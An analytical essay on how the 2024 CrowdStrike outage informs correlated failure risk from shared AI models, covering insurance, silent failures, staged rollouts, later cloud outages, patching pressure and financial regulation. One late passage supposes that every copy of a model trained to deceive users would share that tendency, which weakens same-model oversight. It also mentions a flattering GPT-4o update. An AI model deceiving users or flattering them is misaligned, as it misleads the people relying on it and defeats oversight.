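AI could also leave companies less time to check ordinary software. The ESRB expects AI models to find many more security flaws, which would mean more urgent patches. It says that AI can now turn a flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours, where experts used to need days or weeks. Banks may have to choose between leaving themselves open to attack and testing patches less, which would risk "operational incidents and outages". Such an outage would be an accident, even though the bank had rushed the patch for fear of an attack, and it could happen at a bank that used no AI.

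### Responsibility for the total

Computer Weekly reports that CrowdStrike tells customers in its terms not to use its software for "high value processing", where a failure could endanger life or cause large financial losses. Hospitals and airlines ran it on important computers anyway. Terms like these leave customers with most of the risk, and each customer can at best plan for its own share.

Insurers have begun to consider the risk of simultaneous losses from AI, and many don't want to cover it. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, says the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure at an AI provider. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model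 failures* reports a similar concern at a reinsurance broker.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) tests this risk against the usual conditions for insurance. The risk clearly fails two of them. Losses would not be independent, because every insured company that used the failed model could have a claim at the same time. A premium high enough to cover the largest joint loss would also be more than customers would pay.

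An insurer whose average yearly losses are modest can still face one ruinous year, as in the earlier example of one insurer covering 1,000 organisations. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) assumes, for illustration, a 1% yearly chance of a bad event that affects every customer, with an average loss of $50,000 each. An insurer covering 100,000 customers would owe an average of $50 million a year, but it would owe $5 billion at once when the event happened. Saving that much at $50 million a year would take a century.

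Nobody is yet responsible for the joint exposure to AI either. Most AI suppliers to Canadian finance are outside the scope of regulation, according to OSFI's workshop report, and Cecchetti and colleagues make a similar point about AI providers and European financial authorities. Unlike with Falcon, however, insurers and financial authorities are discussing the joint exposure before a disaster forces them to.

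### Can users do without it?

The outage stopped customers' work because Falcon crashed the computers they needed. If CrowdStrike's service had simply stopped, customers would have lost some protection against attackers, but they could have kept working without it for a few days. An AI model that stops responding is usually closer to that milder case. A hospital that uses a model to read letters, for example, would still have its computers, the letters and staff who can read them.

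AI users have already dealt with many outages. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, covers 17 companies that train and serve their own models. Between January 2025 and October 2026 it recorded 709 disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day, averaging about three hours and 40 minutes. That is roughly 150 hours per company, or about 1% of the period. Most of these disruptions must have been a nuisance rather than a disaster, which suggests that most users could wait a few hours or do the work another way.

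They might not cope as well with an outage of several days, and automatic systems may cope badly even with a short one. In a stress test, *FailureAtlas* (2026) ran 100 AI agents at once and simulated a failure at their main provider. All 100 agents hit the error at the same time and retried immediately. Their waves of requests overwhelmed the program connecting them to the providers, and the system locked up. The agents ran up charges without completing any tasks. This happened during an evaluation of a backup model, so a second supplier was not enough.

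A second vendor may not help if it rents the same AI model as the first. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that use AI to interpret claim documents. If a shared model became unavailable, several insurers might have to delay payments at the same time, including some that had bought from different vendors.

### Why a bad AI update could be easier to reverse

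The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes technicians still repairing machines by hand four days after the CrowdStrike outage. OpenAI, by contrast, restored the previous version of GPT-4o on its own computers in about 24 hours.

Dependence on a shared provider spreads repairs as well as faults. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* notes that when a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the corrected model can benefit. If each insurer had built its own model, each would have to find and fix its own mistakes.

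A language model also rarely runs in the kernel. If it gives a wrong answer, the computer keeps working, and the program using the model may be able to reject the answer. This protection depends on the model's permissions. An agent with permission to release code or change network settings could stop thousands of machines without running in any of their kernels. Bassill, who writes about AI in computer security, thinks the danger from the outage applies "with sharper edges" to AI security tools. Such tools could combine Falcon's privileges with a language model's unpredictability.

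### Crash and silent failure

An easy rollback helps only once someone knows there is something to reverse. On 19 July, people in many countries knew within minutes that their computers had crashed. An AI model that leaves out warnings or gives slightly worse advice may prompt only an occasional complaint.

| | Crash on 19 July 2024 | Silent failure of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | A blue screen | An answer that looks normal |
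| Who notices | Almost everyone affected | A user who happens to check |
| When most harm occurs | After the supplier's correction, while machines await repair | Before the supplier's correction, while people rely on bad output |
| What is left to repair | Computers and backlogs | Decisions that people or agents have already made |

Anthropic's routing fault lasted 30 days. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fault of that length would remove 1.32 million warnings from summaries, and restoring the old model would not put those warnings back. The 300 vendors would still have about 66 million summaries on file from that period, 2% of them incomplete, and nothing would show which ones were affected.

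A vendor that had kept the original letters could run them all through the restored model and look for warnings missing from the first summaries. If that worked perfectly, each of the 600,000 users would have about two incomplete summaries to review. At five minutes per summary, the work would take 110,000 hours in total but only about 11 minutes per user, which is far easier than repairing a crashed computer.

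It would be too late for some people, however. A patient might already have taken the wrong drug, and a borrower might already have signed the loan. A vendor that had deleted the letters to protect patients' privacy could not run them again. If an agent had acted on the summaries automatically, someone would also have to trace what it did.

Discovering a fault can also cause harm. Cecchetti and colleagues note that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they learn of its mistakes. If many investors had bought shares on one model's advice and then learned of a flaw in it, they might all try to sell at once. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that a change to a shared model could likewise lead several insurers to revise their reserves or coverage together. Even if the change improved the model and an insurer was right to respond, its revision could add to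 a shock that none of them had planned for.

### What the financial authorities argue

Financial authorities have warned about shared AI models, but most of their case does not depend on the CrowdStrike outage. Cecchetti and colleagues mention the outage once, with the wrong year, as an example of "lack of substitutability", meaning that a critical service has very few suppliers. The outage doesn't quite fit that description, because CrowdStrike had competitors and a hospital could have bought from one of them the week before. Once the hospital's computers had crashed, a contract with another security company would not have restarted them.

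Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues base their argument about AI on concentration and uniformity. If many institutions use the same model or data source, a flaw in it could make them fail simultaneously, and stress tests based on what banks owe one another would not capture this well. Their later policy note summarising the work leaves the outage out of the passage on substitutability but makes the same argument.

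OSFI's workshop report doesn't mention the outage, but it argues that Canadian finance relies on a small number of AI and cloud suppliers, and that models trained on similar data are more likely to fail together. Asked to choose up to two significant sources of systemic risk, 44% of participants chose autonomous AI that influences markets and 32% chose reliance on a few suppliers. These figures reflect informed opinion at a workshop of just over 50 people and don't measure the risk itself.

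The final report in OSFI's *FIFAI II* series, published in March 2026, cites the outage and Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses to illustrate the damage a single point of failure can do. It suggests that smaller institutions may be more exposed because they depend more on outside vendors. The report presents participants' views, which are not necessarily those of OSFI or the other public bodies involved.

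The ESRB's warning of June 2026 is mainly about attackers who use AI to find and exploit security flaws. It lists dependence on a few AI providers as one of four areas of weakness, but its case for urgency is based on deliberate attacks, so it is not further evidence that a faulty model update could cause an accident like CrowdStrike's.

These documents mostly repeat one argument, that widespread reliance on a few suppliers could make many firms fail together, so they don't amount to several independent findings that the outage foreshadows an AI failure. The outage adds a real case in which firms that relied on the same supplier failed together because of an ordinary mistake.

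### The case that the system coped

A sceptic could draw a more comforting lesson from how quickly most systems recovered. *On the CrowdStrike Incident*, a blog post thezvi published the following Monday, quotes a commenter called Gallabytes who expected most systems to be back to normal by that day. This was roughly right, though Delta took longer. Technicians repaired a very large number of machines in a few days without having rehearsed for a failure of this size.

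The sceptic's case is even stronger for an AI model that visibly stops working, because the provider can repair it centrally and customers have already lived through hundreds of outages. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* found in May 2026 that no joint loss from AI had yet forced governments and insurers to create a common scheme. It also proposes a fair test of its own concern. If a serious failure at an AI provider caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market, the danger would be smaller than underwriters think.

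The record of silent failures is harder to interpret. The same paper cites a companion study of 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026, none of which was attributed to model drift (a change in a model's performance over time). Drift may seldom do serious harm, or its harms may go unrecognised. A patient harmed by a missing warning, for example, would probably appear in the records as the victim of a doctor's oversight, if at all. The absence of recorded incidents is therefore good evidence only about faults that people can recognise.

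*The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* presents the outage as evidence that internet infrastructure is brittle and full of single points of failure. The two views are compatible, because many organisations failed easily and most of them recovered quickly. The quick recovery is a good reason to expect society to survive another obvious outage. It is much weaker evidence about a fault that nobody has noticed, because everyone involved in the recovery knew from the first morning that something was wrong.

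### What follows for catastrophic risk

Thousands of organizations chose CrowdStrike's software separately, and most of those choices were presumably sensible. Together, they made it possible for one company's mistake to stop flights and delay hospital appointments on the same morning, and nobody had to approve that combined risk. AI adoption could create a similar risk, even if every hospital and bank carefully assessed its own use of a model.

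Rules meant to make each organisation safer can push many of them towards the same product. thezvi quotes Mark Atwood, who argued that an auditor would tick one line for a company that used CrowdStrike but open "an expensive new chapter" for one that didn't. Others disputed this, and thezvi found that workable alternatives existed and that many of the requirements came from industry standards, not law. Companies may also have chosen CrowdStrike because it was the better product. But if auditors came to treat one AI model as the safe default, a cautious company would have another reason to choose the model that everyone else used.

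The outage was less severe than the catastrophes people usually have in mind when they discuss the worst risks from AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* considers an event with about $100 billion in direct damage, some 18 times Parametrix's estimate for the outage. It argues that the loss could grow to several trillion dollars if the economy slowed and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A large accident could become a much larger one in this way, but the outage did not. Its direct effects were also mostly reversible, since technicians could repair the computers and airlines could resume flying.

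The outage is also not evidence that AI systems would be misaligned, meaning that they would pursue aims their developers did not intend. It resulted from a programming error in the sensor, which had no aims.

A misaligned model could nonetheless produce a common-cause failure. Copies of a model have the same weights, so if training had given it a tendency to deceive its users in certain circumstances, every copy would have that tendency. Circumstances that triggered it in one copy could trigger it in thousands, and using one copy to supervise another would give little protection. This is presumably one reason why participants at the OSFI workshop suggested that an agent and its overseer should use different models. But this argument assumes that the model already has the tendency. The CrowdStrike outage cannot show whether a real model has one, whether it persists under different instructions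 or whether many copies would act on it together, so these questions require experiments on that model.

Using several different models would help with some dangers and make others worse. thezvi distinguishes between a disaster that happens only if all AI systems fail together and one that any single system could cause. Suppose there are five models, each with an independent 1% chance of going badly wrong. Then

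$$P(\text{all five fail}) = 0.01^5 = 10^{-10}, \qquad P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%.$$

If five AI models each had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one failed would be about 4.9%, and the chance that all five failed would be one in ten billion. If everyone used one model with the same 1% chance of failure, both probabilities would be 1%. Real models are not fully independent, so the contrast would be less extreme. A hospital that loses one supplier's model is better off if it can switch to another. But if a single model could do catastrophic damage by itself, having five of them could make the catastrophe almost five times as likely.

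## Would the remedies adopted since prevent a repeat?

A repeat of the outage would require four conditions. A supplier would have to make a serious mistake (defect) and send it to millions of computers before noticing it (distribution). Its customers would have to rely on those computers for important work (dependence) and be unable to restore them quickly (slow recovery). Removing any one of these conditions would make the outage much smaller.

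Since July 2024, CrowdStrike and Microsoft have worked on the defect, the way updates are distributed, and the recovery of affected machines. Neither has done much to reduce customers' dependence on its products, or has much reason to, since that could mean selling less.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

By 6 August 2024, CrowdStrike had changed how it releases content. New detection rules go first to a small trial group (a canary test), then to successively wider groups, or rings. After each ring, CrowdStrike waits while the sensors report any crashes, slowdowns or floods of false alarms, and it can withdraw the rules before the next ring gets them. Customers can also choose when content arrives and on which machines, so a bank can now try it on laptops before its payment servers get it, as it always could with new sensor versions.

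Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative in November 2024. One part, quick machine recovery, lets a computer that repeatedly fails to start open a small repair version of Windows, connect to the internet and download a fix, so nobody has to repair it in person. Another part lets security companies' software run outside the kernel while it watches for attacks. Microsoft also began to require security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor each stage.

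| Change | Link it breaks | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike tests every field of a template type with a real pattern | Defect | Done for existing types by August 2024 |
| CrowdStrike releases content in rings | Distribution | In place by August 2024 |
| CrowdStrike's customers can delay content | Distribution | First version by August 2024 |
| Falcon detects repeated crashes and starts in a safe mode | Recovery | Announced by July 2025 |
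| Microsoft requires gradual updates from its security partners | Distribution | Partner rule by mid-2025 |
| Security software can run outside the kernel | Defect (a bad read stops one program, not Windows) | Private preview from July 2025 |
| Quick machine recovery | Recovery | Released in August 2025 |

The remedies are mostly new features, which protect only the customers who use them. Quick machine recovery was on by default for home users, few of whom ran Falcon, but companies' administrators had to turn it on. It also worked only on Windows 11, so it would not have restarted Delta's 40,000 servers. It isn't clear how many companies had turned it on by December 2026, or how much of Falcon still ran in the kernel.

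Where quick machine recovery works, it could save a lot of labour. If the tool had repaired 90% of Mass General Brigham's crashed computers, the earlier estimate of 56 hours' work for a team of 200 would fall to less than six hours. But it can only deliver a correction that somebody has already written. On 19 July CrowdStrike had a good file ready after 78 minutes, so this limit would not have been an obstacle.

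### How much a staged rollout saves

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of computers and watched them for the 78 minutes it took to withdraw the file, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

The harm would also have depended on how CrowdStrike chose the 1%. If it had picked 290 of its 29,000 customers, each of those organisations could have lost nearly every Windows machine it had switched on. If it had picked one machine in 100 at every customer, the number of crashes would have been roughly the same, but hardly any hospital would have had to send patients elsewhere.

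Staging works only if the fault appears within the bake time. If $N$ computers will eventually receive an update, and $s(t)$ is the share that has installed it $t$ hours after the release begins, a fault that first shows at time $t$ has already reached

$$N \times s(t)$$

computers. Suppose a company releases an update to 0.1% of 8.5 million computers, then widens it to 1%, 10% and finally all of them. It stops as soon as the first computers show a fault.

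| Fault first shows after | Computers reached, two hours per stage | Computers reached, one day per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 3 hours | 85,000 | 8,500 |
| 5 hours | 850,000 | 8,500 |
| 30 hours | 8.5 million | 85,000 |
| One week | 8.5 million | 8.5 million |

The 19 July file belongs in the first row, so two-hour stages would have been long enough to catch its fault. Most customers would have waited only six hours for the update. One-day stages also catch slower faults, but they make most customers wait three days.

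### Staging a model update

An AI provider can stage an update by sending a small share of requests to the new model. The earlier hypothetical update, which leaves warnings out of 2% of summaries, produced 60 complaints a day across 300 vendors at full scale. If it handled only 1% of the traffic, it would produce about 0.6 a day. A provider that watched for 78 minutes of an eight-hour day would have about a 90% chance of receiving no complaints. After two working weeks it might have six, scattered among the vendors' help desks, and would probably judge the update a success.

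Yet the evidence would be there from the first day. The new model would write 30,000 summaries a day, and about 600 would omit a warning. Comparing 500 of the day's summaries with the original letters would reveal around ten omissions. For a silent failure, a long bake time is therefore worth much less than a good check during a short one. The check also has to test for the right problem. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o had already been through a small trial, in which users seemed to like it.

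Staging would still limit the harm if the provider eventually noticed the fault. In two working weeks, the 1% trial would lose about 6,000 warnings, compared with 600,000 for a full release. Version pinning gives customers some of the same protection.

### Google and Cloudflare

Other large technology companies had months to learn from CrowdStrike's mistake, and at least two of them made a similar one.

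Google Cloud failed around the world on 12 June 2025, almost 11 months after the CrowdStrike outage. Google's incident report traces the failure to Service Control, the system that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google had added code for a new quota check. It released the code region by region, but no region yet had the kind of policy that would make the code run. On 12 June a new policy with blank fields went into the database, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code tried to use a blank field, and Service Control crashed in every region.

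Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. They were able to switch off the faulty code path within 40 minutes because they had built the switch in advance. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one large region, where the restarting servers overloaded a database they all used.

Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025. By the company's account, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate entries. Cloudflare used the results to build a file for a machine-learning model that detects bots, and the duplicates doubled the file's size. When Cloudflare sent the file to servers across its network, it exceeded a fixed limit in the program that read it, and the program crashed.

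Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so Cloudflare produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others. The network recovered and failed again, and engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30 UTC, about three hours after the failures began. Although the file configured an AI model, the crash came from the program that loaded the file, not from the model's output.

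Google and Cloudflare both had procedures for releasing code gradually, but they sent the data that triggered their outages everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike had. Staging the code isn't enough either. Google's new code passed through every region without trouble because nothing had yet triggered the defect. CrowdStrike could likewise have monitored its sensor for five months before wider release and still not found the missing input by July.

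Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026, a year and a half after CrowdStrike's. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) reports that a change to how Cloudflare managed customers' own internet addresses withdrew about 1,100 blocks of them before engineers could reverse it, and that the outage lasted just over six hours. Cloudflare then promised easier rollbacks and better monitoring for changes that spread too fast or too broadly.

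These cases don't show that the industry as a whole learned nothing, since a company that caught a bad file in its first ring would have had no outage to report. There is also some evidence of improvement. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, leaving aside the pandemic years, outages have fallen since about 2022 in the American and British data of Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about failed services.

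### A defect that ran for months without trouble

Microsoft, which had urged security companies to deploy updates safely, had a much longer outage of its own in November 2026. Many customers of Microsoft 365, its package of email and office software, lost their email from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A July update to the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft's email service had introduced the defect that caused the outage.

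The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network before releasing them widely. The update had passed its load tests, but those tests focused on older, weaker machines, which were reasonably assumed to fail first. This defect did more damage on newer, more powerful machines.

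Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams chat service had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak. The automatic system meant to keep the service running helped the failure cascade by moving traffic from unresponsive servers to others, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

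A longer bake time would have done little good, since the update had already run for more than three months. A trial reveals a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur during the trial. A test with newer servers and an unusually heavy load might have found this one in an afternoon.

The defect's age also made recovery harder. In June Microsoft had reversed a faulty update to its Copilot assistant within about an hour of announcing that it was investigating. In November undoing recent changes didn't help, because the faulty change was older. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. An AI provider could face the same difficulty if it discovered that a model had been giving bad advice since a change several versions earlier.

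### The outages of November 2026

The Microsoft outage was one of several that disrupted American life within a week, and many people suspected a common cause. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collected what was known about nine of them, seven of which appear here.

| Organisation | Date in November | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12–13 | Email, Teams and other services | Defect from July |
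| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 | Air traffic network; all US departures stopped | Router installation |
| Workday | 13 | Payroll and timekeeping software | Backup system wrote to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 | Online banking and some transfers | Software bug in its own hardware system |
| United Airlines | 16 | Pilots' applications; departures delayed | Internal technology fault, with no details |
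| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 | Classified internal network | Security patches |
| Apple | 17 | iCloud, Apple Pay and other services | Faulty internal update |

Some of these were large correlated failures. Every American airline depends on the FAA, so the failure of its network stopped them all for about four hours. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights that weekend, according to The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026). FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a congressional committee that the trouble began with a faulty fibre-optic line and a forced router installation in El Dorado, Arkansas, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Associated Press' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) adds that incompatible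 routers flooded the network with messages.

The Chase failure spread much less. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that customers of other banks had trouble mainly when they tried to send money to or from Chase. The other banks' own services kept working.

The stated causes don't connect these organisations. A router in Arkansas had no evident link to Microsoft's email servers or a bug at Chase. United gave too little detail to rule much out, though it saw no sign of an attack. The Microsoft and FAA accounts are specific enough to be hard to reconcile with a single hidden fault, even though the companies have some interest in presenting their failures as isolated.

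Downdetector counted four large outages that week, which is less surprising than it looks. It defines a large outage as more than 50,000 American reports about one company in a day, and records a little more than one a week. If such outages occur independently at an average of 1.1 a week, four or more will fall in the same week about once every 39 weeks. Two other weeks in the previous year had more than four. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, called the cluster "a bit of a coincidence".

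Organisations can also fail around the same time because they are under the same pressure, even if they share no component. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, blamed that week's outages on the strain of fixing security flaws that AI had found. Hochstein notes reports that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same, but found explicit evidence of patching only in the NSA's case. A rush to patch in October can't explain a defect that Microsoft introduced in July. Warner may be right about some of the outages, but that doesn't make the whole week a repeat of CrowdStrike.

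### Patch now or wait?

A disruption at the NSA illustrates the conflict between speed and caution in patching. In October 2026 researchers disclosed serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, and the NSA recommended critical patches. In November the agency's own internal network was disrupted for three days after such patching. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as saying that some systems did not "come back up when you patch them as expected". The disruption came about four weeks after the warning, so haste in the first few days may not explain it.

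Delaying the patches was also risky. The alarm began on Tuesday 20 October, and by Sunday several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws, Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. On Monday the government's cybersecurity agency ordered civilian departments to install the patches by Thursday. A department that normally monitored a patch for two weeks before relying on it could no longer do so. The danger in that first week was less certain than the alarm suggested, because the agency counts failed attempts as exploitation and two security companies had retracted their claims of successful attacks.

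Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls waiting to install patches as technology chief for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund. The patches could "bake in" while other organisations discovered whether they broke anything. Goldstein argues that companies can no longer wait because AI now finds flaws so quickly. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, and Apple fixed more than 300 in one release the month before.

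The risk of a serious breakage depends on the number of fixes as well as their urgency. Suppose each fix has one chance in 1,000 of breaking something important. With 100 fixes, the chance of at least one such breakage is about 10%. With 1,100, it is about 67%, even if the engineers are just as careful with each.

Goldstein's old practice also had an unplanned benefit. Each company waited a different length of time to install a patch, so the rollout was staged and the early installers warned the rest. If a deadline makes everyone install a patch in the same three days, a bad patch reaches them all before the warning does. Waiting also protects a company only if others install the patch first, so not everyone can wait.

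Speed and caution conflict much less for faults that cause an immediate crash than for faults that take weeks to appear. A two-hour trial would have caught CrowdStrike's faulty file, and two hours is short compared with the five days experts took to exploit the PHP flaws. But no urgent patch can wait weeks for a fault to appear.

A rough calculation can compare the crashes that staged updates prevent with the break-ins that the delay allows. CrowdStrike sends about 4,000 content updates a year. Suppose one update in ten years would crash 8.5 million computers. That averages about 212 crashes per update, and catching the fault in the first 1% of computers would reduce the average to about two. If one break-in does as much harm as 100 crashes, staging is worthwhile unless the delay lets in more than about two extra break-ins per update. Only CrowdStrike's rate of updates and the size of the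 outage are real figures; the rest are invented. Counting every crash as equally harmful, whether one computer fails or millions do, also understates the case for staging.

The balance can therefore differ between updates. A rule against an attack already under way might justify short rollout stages, while a rule to gather data on techniques that attackers might someday use could wait a day. CrowdStrike once described its July update as the second kind.

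Even urgent fixes need some staging. On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. According to Cloudflare, it made the main change gradually but switched off an internal testing tool through a system that sent changes to all its servers within seconds. Switching off the tool exposed an old bug, which affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

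### Working without the supplier

Manual fallback removes the dependence on shared systems, because work can continue while the computers are down. Staff at Charleroi airport checked in passengers by hand in July 2024, and some Microsoft customers switched to phone calls and paper in November 2026.

A manual fallback needs staff, however, and an organisation that has automated a job may no longer have enough. Suppose a hospital receives 500 referral letters a day. If a doctor needs six minutes to read a letter and one minute to read an AI summary, losing the model raises the daily reading time from about eight hours to 50. The hospital could manage for a day by reading the urgent letters first, but after a week it would have a serious backlog. If the model failed silently, nobody would start the fallback, because the summaries would still be arriving.

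Organisations need to rehearse a fallback to know that it works, but a rehearsal can go wrong. Workday's outage reportedly began with a test of its disaster-recovery site, which unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. Testing backups is still worthwhile because it is better to discover such a fault at a planned time than during a real emergency, but the live system needs protection from the test.

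A second supplier also reduces dependence, if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first and has enough spare capacity. AI providers can't add capacity as fast as ordinary web services can, because the hardware that runs AI models is specialised, expensive and scarce, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, quoted by CRN. Suppose two providers of equal size each use 70% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers move to the other, demand there reaches 140% of capacity, and both sets of customers get poor service. A contract with a second supplier could therefore protect one hospital very well, but it would offer much less protection if 1,000 hospitals had the same plan.

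### Maps, liability and oversight

A dependency map, which records who relies on which supplier, shows which dependence most needs a fallback, but it doesn't remove any dependence by itself. No single customer had much reason to pay for such a map, but the EU now requires financial firms to supply the data for one. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made banks and insurers keep registers of their technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. European supervisors can combine the registers to see which suppliers many firms share.

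Liability gives a supplier a stronger reason to test its updates, which helps catch defects, and to release them in stages, which limits how far a defect spreads. The liability limits in CrowdStrike's contracts weaken that incentive considerably, though a victory for Delta in its lawsuit would strengthen it for other suppliers too.

The EU's revised product liability directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. People injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. A patient harmed by a faulty AI summary might benefit, but would still have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury. The directive does not cover a company's lost business, so it would not have helped an airline in Delta's position.

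Public oversight could help at several stages, because a supervisor can ask a supplier how it tests changes, how widely it sends them out and how it would recover from a failure. DORA lets European authorities designate suppliers as critical to finance, inspect them and make recommendations. They can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information, but they mostly rely on pressure, including from its customers, to get a recommendation carried out.

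The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, has 19 names. They include Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, which sell access to AI models, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or CrowdStrike. DORA therefore reaches some AI models, including Google's own, through the cloud companies that sell them. A bank that buys directly from OpenAI still has to manage that risk itself, and record the contract if it counts as a technology service. The authorities review the list every year, but it isn't clear that they had added a specialist AI company by December 2026.

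Britain's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025. They cover testing, incident reports and the mapping of a supplier's own dependencies, but they bind a company only after the Treasury designates it, however many British banks rely on it. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies, and urged it to designate the main AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

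Both regimes are also limited to finance. A supervisor could use them to ask how an AI provider's failure would affect payments, but not how many hospitals would lose their letter summaries at the same time.
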